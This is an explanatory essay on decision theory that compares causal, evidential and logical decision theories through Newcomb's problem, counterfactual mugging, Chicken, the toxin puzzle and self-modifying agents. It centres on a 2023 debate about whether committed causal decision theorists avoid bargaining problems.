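# Do causal decision theorists who adopt updateless policies avoid bargaining problems? What commitment does and does not buy

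## The decision theories, the games and the argument in dispute

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. The disagreement makes no difference in most everyday choices, but it matters when other agents can predict the chooser or reason in the same way.

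Bargaining often involves agents of this kind, since each side tries to work out what the other will accept. Some writers therefore expect agents with the right decision theory to avoid damaging stand-offs. A narrower claim concerns causal decision theorists, who judge an act only by what it causes. They can often gain by committing in advance to a policy that a rival theory would recommend. The claim is that, once committed, they do no worse than followers of the rival theory and no longer have bargaining problems.

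### Newcomb's problem and three ways to choose

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent stands in front of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases, put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She has already made her prediction and left.

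Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. An act may be evidence for an outcome without causing it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that only the causal link counts. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is already full or empty when the agent chooses. If p is the probability that it is full, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the causal decision theorist takes both. Usually the predictor has foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

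Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that it would be best news to learn one had chosen. Learning that one had taken a single box would make it 99% likely that the box was full, which gives an expected $990,000. Learning that one had taken both would give 1% of $1,000,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $11,000. The evidential decision theorist takes one box. The standard complaint against EDT is that it confuses good news with good effects. Suppose that smoking goes together with cancer only because a lesion causes both the cancer and the love of smoking. On the usual reading an evidential decision theorist gives up smoking, although giving it up protects nobody. (Some defenders of EDT dispute that reading.)

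Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of views that includes updateless decision theory and functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend. Its adherents evaluate an act as the output of a decision procedure on which other things, such as predictions of the act, may also depend. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two distant calculators. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they will show the same answer to the same sum. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's procedure. If the agent supposes that its procedure outputs "take both", it must also suppose that the model gave the same output and that the opaque box is probably empty. So the agent takes only the opaque box. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent smokes, because the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning.

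Causal decision theorists answer the objection that one-boxers end up richer by arguing that the predictor offers irrational people a better pair of boxes, and that a rational person makes the best of the worse pair. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, regardless of the agent's reasoning, and that an agent has some control over what it does. Neither side has persuaded the other. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that he refereed their paper for a journal and asked for major revisions, that the editors rejected it, and that he thinks the account is wrong.

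### Commitment, and policies that ignore later news

Both camps agree that a causal decision theorist who hears about Newcomb's problem before the prediction should commit to taking one box. Schwarz calls this advice uncontroversial. A commitment is an earlier act that removes later options or penalizes them, and it is credible if others have good reason to believe it will hold. Schwarz has in mind the strongest kind, which turns the later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. The later self then has no decision to make, so the agent never departs from CDT.

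Yudkowsky and Soares explain why the causal decision theorist wants this commitment by comparing it with a second one. The first binds the agent, before the prediction, to one-box. The second binds it not to smoke, and takes effect before the cancer spreads. A causal decision theorist readily accepts the first, because signing causes a much better chance of the million, and rejects the second, because signing would not improve its health. A functional decision theorist needs neither contract. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it can simply adopt the best disposition when the moment comes.

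In Newcomb's problem the agent acts without knowing what is in the opaque box. A harder case arises when the agent has already had bad news. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a being called Omega, which is honest and predicts people accurately. Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. An agent disposed to pay can expect

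0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and an agent disposed to refuse can expect nothing. In Nesov's story, however, the agent first hears of the arrangement when the coin has already landed tails. Paying now loses $100 and brings in nothing, and Omega will never return.

We can judge a policy *ex ante*, by what the agent knew when choosing it, or *ex post*, by what is known afterwards. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 ex ante, before the toss, and −$100 ex post. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that a fight always leaves the parties worse off ex post than some settlement would have, but that each may still have had good reason ex ante to risk one.

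An updateless policy is a plan from observations to acts which the agent chooses for its expected value under a prior (the probabilities it starts from) and follows even when later information makes an act in the plan look bad. An agent with such a policy still learns that the coin landed tails, but it pays because the plan that includes paying on tails had the higher expected value before the toss. A causal decision theorist who has seen tails and has made no commitment keeps the money. It could have reached the same result as the updateless agent by signing a contract before the toss, a step the updateless agent doesn't need. Nesov's example is an agreement with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if one refuses Omega, so that refusing costs more than paying, but his story leaves no time to sign one.

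The value of an updateless policy depends on the agent's prior. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, which pays $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent thinks it will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and refusing is worth q × $10,000, so refusing is better once q exceeds about one third. Two updateless agents with different priors can therefore adopt opposite policies without either making a mistake.

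### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

So far only one agent has had anything at stake. In the two games below, two players choose at the same time, and each cares about its own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player may cooperate or defect. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each may swerve or dare (keep going straight). The first number in each pair is the first player's payoff. The payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma are a common choice, also used in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*.

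| What the players do | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate / both swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| First defects or dares, second cooperates or swerves | 5, 0 | 5, 1 |
| First cooperates or swerves, second defects or dares | 0, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Both defect / both dare | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken differ only in how a player ranks the two worst outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the worst outcome is to cooperate alone, whereas in Chicken a crash is worse than being the only one who swerves.

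That small change alters what each player wants to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. It pays 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way end with 1 each, although both would prefer 3 each. This is a collective action problem, in which individual incentives keep the parties from an outcome they all prefer. LDT has its best-known success in this game. In a version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, an agent plays against a psychological twin who reasons exactly as it does. Causal decision theorists defect and get $1,000 each. Functional decision theorists expect the twin to make the same choice they do, so they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. A causal decision theorist has its own remedy if it can credibly promise to cooperate on condition that the other player does too.

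In Chicken, the best move depends on what the other driver does. If the other driver swerves, daring yields 5 and swerving yields 3. If the other driver dares, swerving yields 1 and daring yields 0. Game theorists call a pair of moves an equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only its own move. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and in each of them one player dares and the other swerves. Both are efficient (or "Pareto-optimal"), which means that no other outcome would help one player without hurting the other, but each player prefers the equilibrium in which it is the one that dares.

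*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. The paper distinguishes bargaining problems from pure coordination, where there are several equilibria but the players don't mind which one they reach, such as driving on the left or on the right. It also distinguishes them from dilemmas with one obvious cooperative outcome. Chicken meets the definition, but the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma does not, because its only equilibrium, mutual defection, is inefficient.

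In Chicken, the two payoffs add up to 6 in three of the four cells, so the players are in effect dividing six points as 5 and 1, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5. If both dare, they get nothing. The even split is unstable, because a player who is sure that the other will swerve does better to dare. There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each player dares with probability 2/3, but they then crash four times in nine and average only about 1.67 points each.

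A fair coin that both drivers can see would do better. The first driver dares if it lands heads, the second dares if it lands tails, and the other backs down. Each can then expect 3 points, and neither gains by disobeying the coin if the other obeys it. Stastny and colleagues regard such a coin as the most reasonable solution in symmetric games, where the players could change places without changing the game. In asymmetric games, different reasonable standards of fairness can favour different outcomes. Even in Chicken, though, both players have to agree to toss the coin, and a player who is confident that the other will back down expects to score more by refusing.

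DiGiovanni notes that the Prisoner's Dilemma can become a bargaining problem if the players can randomise together. Suppose they can bind themselves to a lottery with even chances of "both cooperate" and "only the first defects". The first player then expects 4 points and the second 1.5. The second still prefers that to the 1 point from mutual defection, so the first might hold out for this lottery, and the second might hold out for its mirror image. The clear contrast between the games applies to the one-shot versions in the table, without joint randomisation.

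### The exchange of August 2023

DiGiovanni published his post on LessWrong, an online forum, on 30 August 2023. He was writing about the risk of conflict between advanced AI systems, but the disputed part of the post concerns agents in general. He made two claims there, and one reader thought he could not hold both.

Adherents of LDT often say that agents who follow it will end up with more resources than causal decision theorists. DiGiovanni answered that a causal decision theorist can commit to any policy worth having ex ante, and so need not end up with less. He also argued that even capable, updateless agents may make incompatible demands when they bargain, since each of two updateless drivers may dare, expecting the other to swerve.

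The reader, a commenter who goes by "interstice", objected that the first claim undermines the second. Set out in steps, the objection has three premises:

1. A causal agent will commit to the policies that LDT recommends, or it will lose resources to agents who follow them.
2. An agent that has so committed acts as an LDT agent.
3. Agents who act as LDT agents have no bargaining problems.

If causal decision theorists suffer no competitive disadvantage, they must have committed to LDT's policies (first premise). They therefore act as LDT agents (second premise) and no longer have their bargaining problems (third premise). interstice concludes that anyone who insists that the problems remain must admit that CDT is a competitive disadvantage.

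Interstice supported the first premise with counterfactual mugging. A causal decision theorist who knew that the game was coming would commit to paying, because the commitment offers an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100. One who did not know would have reason to make a broad commitment covering all such situations. One who made neither commitment would expect to end up with less than an LDT agent. On the second premise, interstice asked whether committing to do what is good ex ante, even where it is bad ex post, is not "essentially the same as LDT". Another commenter, Chris Leong, similarly wrote that if causal decision theorists often turn themselves into LDT agents, it is broadly accurate to say that CDT is losing the competition. He granted that the result would strictly be something else, which people call "Son-of-CDT", but thought the difference was usually a technicality.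 The third premise got the least support. Interstice said it followed from the commitment, because once the agents are bound to act like LDT agents, the problems with bargaining "won't come up".

DiGiovanni rejects the second and third premises and accepts the first only in part. He agrees that a causal decision theorist should commit when others will notice the commitment and treat the theorist better as a result, and his own claim about competition depends on this. He denies the first premise when committing influences nobody. An agent that faces Omega after the toss, with no earlier chance to commit, loses $100 by paying, and he sees no reason why such losses should help LDT agents prosper.

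His objection to the second premise follows from the same distinction. An agent may act as LDT recommends wherever its commitment changes what others expect of it, and act differently everywhere else. He cares most about the case of an agent that could commit to a fair demand but whose values and prior favour a tougher one, and whose counterparts will make their own commitments before they can observe what it has done. He doubts that competition pushes such agents towards the fair demand. He also would not describe a commitment to a mutually beneficial deal as "acting like an LDT agent".

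DiGiovanni thinks that interstice misread him on the third premise. Interstice took the post to argue that causal decision theorists bargain badly because they fail to adopt LDT's policies, but DiGiovanni replied that he had never attributed the failures to CDT. An LDT agent may meet counterparts who do not consult LDT at all, or who consult it but still decide by a mixture of other methods and assumptions. An agent that expects the other side to give in also has a reason to make its own decision independent of the other side's, which removes the link that LDT agents would need to coordinate.

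The two positions do not correspond to one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. DiGiovanni describes himself as very sympathetic to one-boxing, and says that others got him to accept, reluctantly, that this gives no reason to expect one-boxers to win out. He thinks that capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic fights, and that tough demands will not be the norm because they are riskier than fair ones. He denies only that an agent's decision theory, or its commitment to act on one, guarantees that result.

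## What the act of committing causes, and what the policy is credited with

Whether a committed causal decision theorist has effectively become an LDT agent depends on where the benefit of committing comes from. Game theorists explained that benefit through ordinary cause and effect decades before anyone described an updateless policy.

### Why giving up options can pay

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will go no higher than $16,000. The seller has little reason to take his word for it, because every buyer has a reason to say the same. Schelling's solution is for the buyer to make the claim true by making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all,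 so he would rather lose the house. If the seller has seen the bet and has no better offer, she does best to accept $16,000.

The buyer has gained up to $4,000 by making some of his own options worse. If nobody else were involved, he would gain nothing this way, since he could already ignore the options he didn't want. He can gain in bargaining because the seller acts on what she expects him to do. The bet therefore helps him only if it is binding and she learns of it while she can still change her price.

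Schelling applies the same reasoning to promises. The legal right to be sued helps companies borrow, because few people would lend to a company they could not take to court. By making default expensive for itself, a borrower can get a loan that nobody would otherwise give it.

### Two ways to value a policy

The *causal value* of a commitment measures gains like the house buyer's. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a formula for causal choice that we can adapt. Its formula uses s for the hidden state of the world, meaning facts that the agent cannot see and its act cannot affect, such as the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist averages the act's value over the possible hidden states, using the probabilities they already assign to those states. An evidential decision theorist first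 revises those probabilities given the act. The causal calculation treats the act as an intervention. In a diagram of causes and effects, one sets the act by hand and deletes every arrow leading into it, so that the act gives no evidence about its causes.

For the act of committing to a policy π at time t, this gives

causal value = Σ P_t(s) × [U(commit to π, s) − U(do not commit, s)].

The sum runs over the hidden states, P_t(s) is the probability of s at time t, and U is the expected utility of what follows. The time determines which facts belong to the hidden state. Committing can affect predictions made after t, so these enter through U, but it cannot change predictions already made, which are part of s.

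The *policy value* is the expected utility of the policy under the agent's prior, P_0, supposing that the agent's decision procedure outputs that policy:

policy value = Σ P_0(s, supposing the procedure outputs π) × U(π, s).

Here the probabilities of the hidden states may vary with the policy. A past prediction counts in the policy's favour if the prediction would have differed had the procedure's output differed. The formula contains no time t, so it doesn't matter whether the agent ever had a chance to commit.

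The supposition in the second formula is hard to make precise. Schwarz points out that functional decision theorists evaluate each act by supposing that their theory recommends it, which is mathematically false for every act but one. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, and he knows of no good model for reasoning from impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares list this problem as the main open question for their theory.

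The difficulty does little harm in the standard puzzles, because their setup specifies how closely the prediction follows the procedure. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a Newcomb predictor who is right 75% of the time. The policy of one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and the policy of two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. In a negotiation, nobody specifies how much the other side's demand would have varied with one's own, and the policy value of a demand depends heavily on that figure.

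### Counterfactual mugging at three moments

The two values can differ greatly in counterfactual mugging. In Nesov's game, Omega tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Suppose that Omega predicts perfectly by examining the agent before the toss, and that an agent without a commitment will refuse to pay.

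| The agent's first chance to commit | Causal value | Policy value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega examines it | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| After the prediction, before the toss | −$50 | +$4,950 |
| None before it sees tails | −$100 (for paying now) | +$4,950 |

An agent that commits before the examination causes Omega to predict that it will pay, so a causal decision theorist and an updateless agent both arrive at Nesov's figure of $4,950.

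Now suppose the agent hears of the game only after Omega has made its prediction. Let r be the probability that Omega has predicted payment. The agent can expect r × $5,000 from the heads side of the coin whether or not it commits. Committing adds only an even chance of losing $100, so its causal value is −$50 whatever r is. The policy's acausal benefit is the $5,000 difference between −$50 and +$4,950, which is half of Omega's $10,000 prize.

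An accurate Omega will usually have predicted even a late commitment, so agents who commit late will end up richer on average than agents who do not, just as one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. A causal decision theorist accepts this but still declines to commit, because committing would not change what Omega has already predicted.

In Nesov's own case, where the coin has already landed tails, a causal decision theorist refuses and an updateless agent pays. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Counterfactual Mugging* adds that an evidential decision theorist refuses too. Evidential decision theorists take one box in Newcomb's problem, but here the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so evidence that Omega would have paid it on heads is worth nothing to it.

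So an agent pays only if it departs from CDT in two ways. It has to let Omega's prediction vary with the policy, and it has to keep using the probabilities from before the toss. The table gives the value of paying under each combination.

| | Probabilities before the toss | Probabilities after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction held constant | −$50 | −$100 |
| Prediction varies with the policy | +$4,950 | −$100 |

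*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the same point formally. To act as it would ideally have committed to act, an agent must choose a decision rule instead of a single decision, and must stop conditioning on what it has observed. The paper uses the name "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection" because an agent gains nothing by selecting a policy after conditioning on its observations. Thinking in terms of whole policies makes even less difference to a causal decision theorist. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on an entire future policy gives a causal agent the same beliefs about what it will observe next as intervening on its next act alone.

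A causal decision theorist with an early chance to commit to paying would do so even if Omega predicted only slightly better than chance. If Omega predicts correctly with probability a, paying beats refusing ex ante by $5,000 × (2a − 1) − $50, which is positive when a exceeds 50.5%.

One reader of Nesov's post tried to make paying Omega seem natural with an example. Two tickets remain in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and one of them must win. While you are out, a neighbour buys one on your behalf for $100, and it loses. Most people would feel they should repay him. Other readers answered that repaying a friend keeps the friendship going and encourages him to do such favours again. Nesov excluded such causal benefits by making Omega's offer unique, so the example does little to support paying Omega.

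A causal decision theorist may also pay without having committed if it suspects that it is a simulation the predictor is running to make the prediction. Cooper and colleagues calculate that in Newcomb's problem, an agent who gives this an even chance expects one-boxing to bring in 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing, on purely causal grounds. If Omega decides what to do on heads by simulating an agent that sees tails, the corresponding expected gain from paying is again 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

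This works only if the simulated agent cares about the money the real one receives. Cooper and colleagues show that whenever the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's policy, a causal decision theorist can find the best ex ante policy acceptable, given suitable beliefs about which copy it is. When the prediction jumps abruptly, in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind make that policy acceptable. The third row of the first table therefore assumes an agent that is confident it is the real one.

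### When the two values agree

The two values are equal when every relevant prediction is causally downstream of the commitment, the commitment is free and certain to hold, and the agent still has the prior by which it judges the policy. Under those conditions, no hidden fact that matters to the outcome varies with the policy, so both formulas use the same probabilities for the same outcomes.

Everitt and colleagues use a contract in Newcomb's problem to show why timing matters. For $300,000, the agent can bind itself to pay a further $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal decision theorist signs if it gets the offer before the prediction. The $2,000 penalty exceeds the $1,000 it would gain by taking the second box, so the predictor expects it to take only one, and it ends up with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. After the prediction, it refuses, because signing would cost it $300,000 plus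 the $1,000 in the transparent box, which it would have to leave behind. An evidential decision theorist never signs, because it would take one box anyway, and it gets the full million. A causal decision theorist that commits early can therefore still end up poorer than a rival if the commitment has a price.

The commitment must affect the prediction, not just precede it. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who bases the prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. If the agent commits at thirty and the predictor consults the DNA record ten years later, the prediction comes after the commitment but does not depend on it. A causal decision theorist therefore still recommends two-boxing from any point of view after birth.

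Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a blackmailer who has stolen an AI system's original source code and studies it before deciding whether to make a threat. The system has time to change its own code in between and could bind itself to refuse. But the blackmailer is reading the old copy, which the change would not affect, so a causal decision theorist sees no point in making it. (What such an agent would do if it could rewrite its whole decision procedure is a larger question, which the next section takes up.)

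### Committing and keeping the commitment

These figures help explain a passage in the 2023 exchange that can seem contradictory. Interstice argued that causal decision theorists would want to commit to acting in ways that were "non-causally beneficial", so selection would favour acting non-causally. DiGiovanni agreed that an agent who had not committed would find the act worthwhile only on acausal and updateless grounds, but replied that the act of committing has causal benefits.

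His two statements are consistent because they concern different acts at different times. Handing over $100 after tails is worth −$100 to an uncommitted causal decision theorist, and the only reason to do it is the value of the policy. Signing a contract before Omega's examination is worth +$4,950 because of what it causes Omega to do. The agent can still follow CDT when it pays, because the contract has made refusing cost more than paying.

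Derek Parfit drew a similar distinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using a case from Schelling. An armed robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Parfit held that taking the drug was rational but that what the man did under its influence was still irrational.

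DiGiovanni compares the case to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Critics sometimes call this view self-defeating, because people who calculate consequences at every step do worse than people who follow rules. He replies that someone who follows a rule because of its good consequences is still a consequentialist. The second row of the first table shows a difference in behaviour, so the dispute is not only about labels. If the first chance to commit comes after Omega's prediction, a causal decision theorist turns it down and later refuses to pay, whereas an updateless agent pays. Interstice's second premise, that a committed causal agent acts as an LDT agent, therefore holds when the agent could commit in time, but not in general.

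A causal decision theorist needs to make a commitment because merely forming a good plan may achieve nothing. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz discusses an example by Arif Ahmed. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

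On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, the agent should take one box and then bet on "right". It would do better to take both boxes and bet on "wrong", which yields $175 instead of $125 if the predictor expected one-boxing, and −$25 instead of −$75 if she expected two-boxing. Schwarz does not regard this as a flaw in CDT, because the agent cannot control its later bet when it chooses its boxes, and it knows that it will trust the predictor when it bets. He recommends treating one's future acts like another person's. On that view, committing is a way to influence what that person does, while a plan without a commitment only expresses a wish about it.

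### The hitchhiker and the toxin

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as counterfactual mugging but a friendlier predictor. A man's car breaks down in a desert at night. He stops the only other driver and offers her a large reward, payable when they reach his home. He cannot lie convincingly, and they both know that once he is home he will have no selfish reason to pay, so she drives off without him.

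Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker and the reward is $1,000. If he can bind himself to pay before the driver decides, the causal value of doing so is +$999,000. If he only thinks of it once they are on the road and she is certain to take him home, the causal value is −$1,000. The policy value of paying is +$999,000 in both cases. Schelling's remark about companies suggests the obvious remedy of signing a note that the driver could enforce in court.

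The case for paying is stronger in Parfit's hitchhiker than in counterfactual mugging, because the man who pays has actually been saved. But once he is safe at home, his rescue gives him no causal reason to pay, since keeping the money will not return him to the desert.

Both examples give the agent some external means of committing. Gregory Kavka removed it in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers $1,000,000 to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, and the winner receives the money the next morning and keeps it whether or not they drink that afternoon. Kavka does not allow hypnosis, contracts with third parties or other tricks that would force the winner to drink.

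A causal decision theorist would use any means of making the drinking certain before midnight, since the scan comes afterwards and a million dollars easily outweighs a day's illness. But the only means left is deciding to drink. The agent knows that by the afternoon it will already have the money or not, and drinking will only make it ill. It therefore expects not to drink, so it cannot sincerely intend to. Kavka concluded that we cannot form intentions at will, because what we intend depends on our reasons for the act itself and not on the rewards for intending it. An updateless agent's plan, however, includes drinking, and the agent expects to follow the plan, so the scanner detects a real intention.

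Interstice's first premise is that a causal decision theorist will commit to LDT's policies wherever that has causal value. The toxin puzzle shows that this holds only if some available act counts as committing. Without such an act, the causal decision theorist misses the million that the updateless agent gets, even though it has a chance to decide before the scan.

Schwarz's post on functional decision theory suggests that an agent can also commit by changing what he cares about. His example is a blackmail victim so proud that he would rather be exposed than pay. A hitchhiker who would feel worse about breaking his word than about losing $1,000 has an ordinary causal reason to pay. The driver can see this in his face, so he needs neither a contract nor an updateless policy, but he must have acquired the scruple before he met her.

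### The nervous job candidate

Most people acquire such traits gradually and only partly by choice. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares argues that problems like Newcomb's are common in everyday life because people constantly reveal how they are going to act, through facial expressions, posture and tone of voice, and others respond to what they reveal. He mentions two acquaintances who could not keep a job. Both thought behaving unreliably was the best choice each time, but neither could look reliable while doing it.

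His worked example is a shy candidate at a job interview. The interviewer's attitude depends on the candidate's demeanour, and the candidate then chooses whether to act boldly or timidly.

| | Confident demeanour | Shy demeanour |
|---|---|---|
| Acts boldly | $100,000 | −$10 |
| Acts timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

The $100,000 is the value of the job, and the −$10 is the embarrassment of being laughed at. Once the interview has begun, acting timidly is never worse than acting boldly, and it is $10 better if the interviewer has already noticed a shy demeanour. But Soares says that people look shy if they know they are going to be timid and confident if they know they are going to be bold. So a candidate who expects to reason causally in the interview walks in looking shy and gets nothing, while one who commits to boldness beforehand gets the job.

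Soares and DiGiovanni agree on that advice but disagree about what it shows. Soares grants that a causal decision theorist would commit to being bold, but says that following through means using something other than causal reasoning during the interview. DiGiovanni calls that misleading because a candidate who has committed no longer has the timid option, so causal reasoning could not lead him to choose it. DiGiovanni compares the method to "fake it 'til you make it": the candidate acts boldly, which builds up his confidence, which in turn affects the interviewer.

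DiGiovanni's reading of where the benefit comes from fits Soares's own description better. The candidate first knows that he will be bold, and this knowledge makes him appear confident, so his resolution causes the interviewer's impression. The causal value of resolving in time is therefore the full $100,000, with no acausal benefit left over.

DiGiovanni also argues that a candidate who has not resolved in time cannot make up for it by acting boldly for acausal reasons. Even if candidates who act boldly generally tend to look confident, this one already knows that he feels shy and that he would be bold only to benefit from that correlation. Given this knowledge, his boldness is no further evidence that he looked confident when he came in. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. DiGiovanni claims only that the candidate knows enough about his own motives for the argument to work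 here, not that people understand their motives perfectly.

Soares has a better case about what happens during the interview. If the resolution is only a state of mind, the candidate could still choose to be timid and save a few dollars in expectation. He can foresee this, which puts him in the same position as the person who cannot intend to drink the toxin. DiGiovanni's answer requires a resolution that removes the option, such as one that practice has turned into a reflex.

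Chris Leong raised a related objection in the comments on DiGiovanni's post. DiGiovanni had said that keeping a poker face is just controlling one's expression to send profitable signals. Leong answered that a player can try to look like someone who will not fold, but that this is not quite the same as being certain not to fold. He argued that people can causally influence how they appear in various ways, but that none of these is equivalent to being the kind of person who acts that way.

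DiGiovanni replied that being that kind of person seems to be a habit that one develops over time and that causally affects how others react, much as with the job candidate. Leong objected that trying to develop a habit is still different from directly being that kind of person, and that the difference is worth keeping in mind even if it seems slight.

Leong is right that trying to become bold and being bold have different values. Suppose that the candidate's attempt to become bold succeeds with probability 0.7, and that otherwise he stays timid. The causal value of trying is then $70,000, less the cost of the practice, whereas the policy of being bold is worth $100,000 to someone who can follow it. A causal decision theorist who has to acquire the trait may therefore get less from it than an agent who already has it. This does not show that the trait works acausally, since even a person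 who is bold by nature gets the job because the interviewer sees a confident candidate.

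## The agent a causal decision theorist would turn itself into

An agent that can edit its own reasoning or build a successor could replace its whole decision procedure at once, rather than bind itself to one act at a time. Interstice's second premise, that a committed causal agent acts as an LDT agent, looks most plausible in this case, because the agent would no longer choose by CDT afterwards. Leong calls the resulting agent "Son-of-CDT"; a plainer name is the self-modified causal agent.

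### One chance to rewrite

Suppose an agent follows CDT until time m. At m it can install any decision rule without penalty, and that rule will govern everything it does from then on. A rule here means a full set of instructions, covering every situation the agent might meet and everything it might know at the time.

Installing a rule is an act, so the agent judges it by what it causes. It uses the probabilities it holds at m, holds fixed whatever the installation cannot affect, and picks the rule ρ with the highest

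Σ P_m(s) × U(install ρ, s).

This is the earlier formula for causal value with a whole rule in place of a single commitment, so the hidden state s still includes predictions already made.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time examines the agent after m. Installing "take one box" is then worth $990,000 and installing "take both" $11,000, the same figures that an evidential decision theorist uses in front of the boxes. The causal agent can use them at m because its choice of rule affects what the predictor will find, so it installs "take one box".

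Now suppose she examined the agent before m. The new rule cannot change what is in the opaque box, so "take both" is worth $1,000 more. The agent installs "take both" for these cases, and the new agent will follow that rule even though it expects the opaque box to be empty.

Even if the predictor read the old code and worked out exactly which rule the agent would install, this makes no difference to the causal agent, since installing another rule would not change what the predictor has put in the box. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an online encyclopedia entry, likewise says that the new agent takes one box if Omega, the predictor, examined the new agent itself, but takes both if Omega examined the parent and deduced what successor the parent would write.

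A prediction counts as "after m" if it depends causally on the rewriting and as "before m" otherwise. A predictor who relies on an old DNA record therefore counts as "before m" however late she consults it. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) describes a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does can causally influence that prediction, so even a causal decision theorist with unlimited power to bind itself takes both boxes and gets only the thousand.

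### Copies made before and after

The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy works the same way. The payoffs are the same as before, so a lone defector gets 5 and the player it exploits gets 0.

If someone copies the agent after m, the copy contains whatever rule the agent installed. Each player gets 3 if the rule is to cooperate with such copies and 1 if it is to defect, so the agent installs the rule to cooperate. The agent causes, in the ordinary sense, the copy's cooperation by writing the code that the copier duplicates.

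If the copy was made before m, the outcome depends on what the copy can do. A copy that remains a causal decision theorist will defect, and the new agent does best to defect as well. An LDT agent would also defect against that opponent, because the opponent's procedure differs from its own.

The two kinds of agent differ when the copy can also rewrite itself at m, in a separate room. Both have the same code and the same evidence, so they will install the same rule, and both know it. But neither choice causes the other. Let c be the probability that the copy installs cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 3c, and defecting is worth 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c. Defecting is better by 1 + c whatever c is, so two causal decision theorists both install defection and get 1 each. Two LDT agents in the same position would treat their choices as the single output of a shared procedure, so they would cooperate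 and get 3 each.

(The calculation assumes that neither can read the other's new rule before playing. If they could, each might install a rule that cooperates only with rules that cooperate in return. Such conditional commitments come up again later.)

| Case | Self-modified causal agent | LDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor examines the agent after m | One box, $990,000 | One box, $990,000 |
| Predictor examined the agent before m | Both boxes, $11,000 | One box, $990,000 |
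| Copy made after m | Cooperates, 3 each | Cooperates, 3 each |
| Copy made before m, which also rewrites itself | Defects, 1 each | Cooperates, 3 each |

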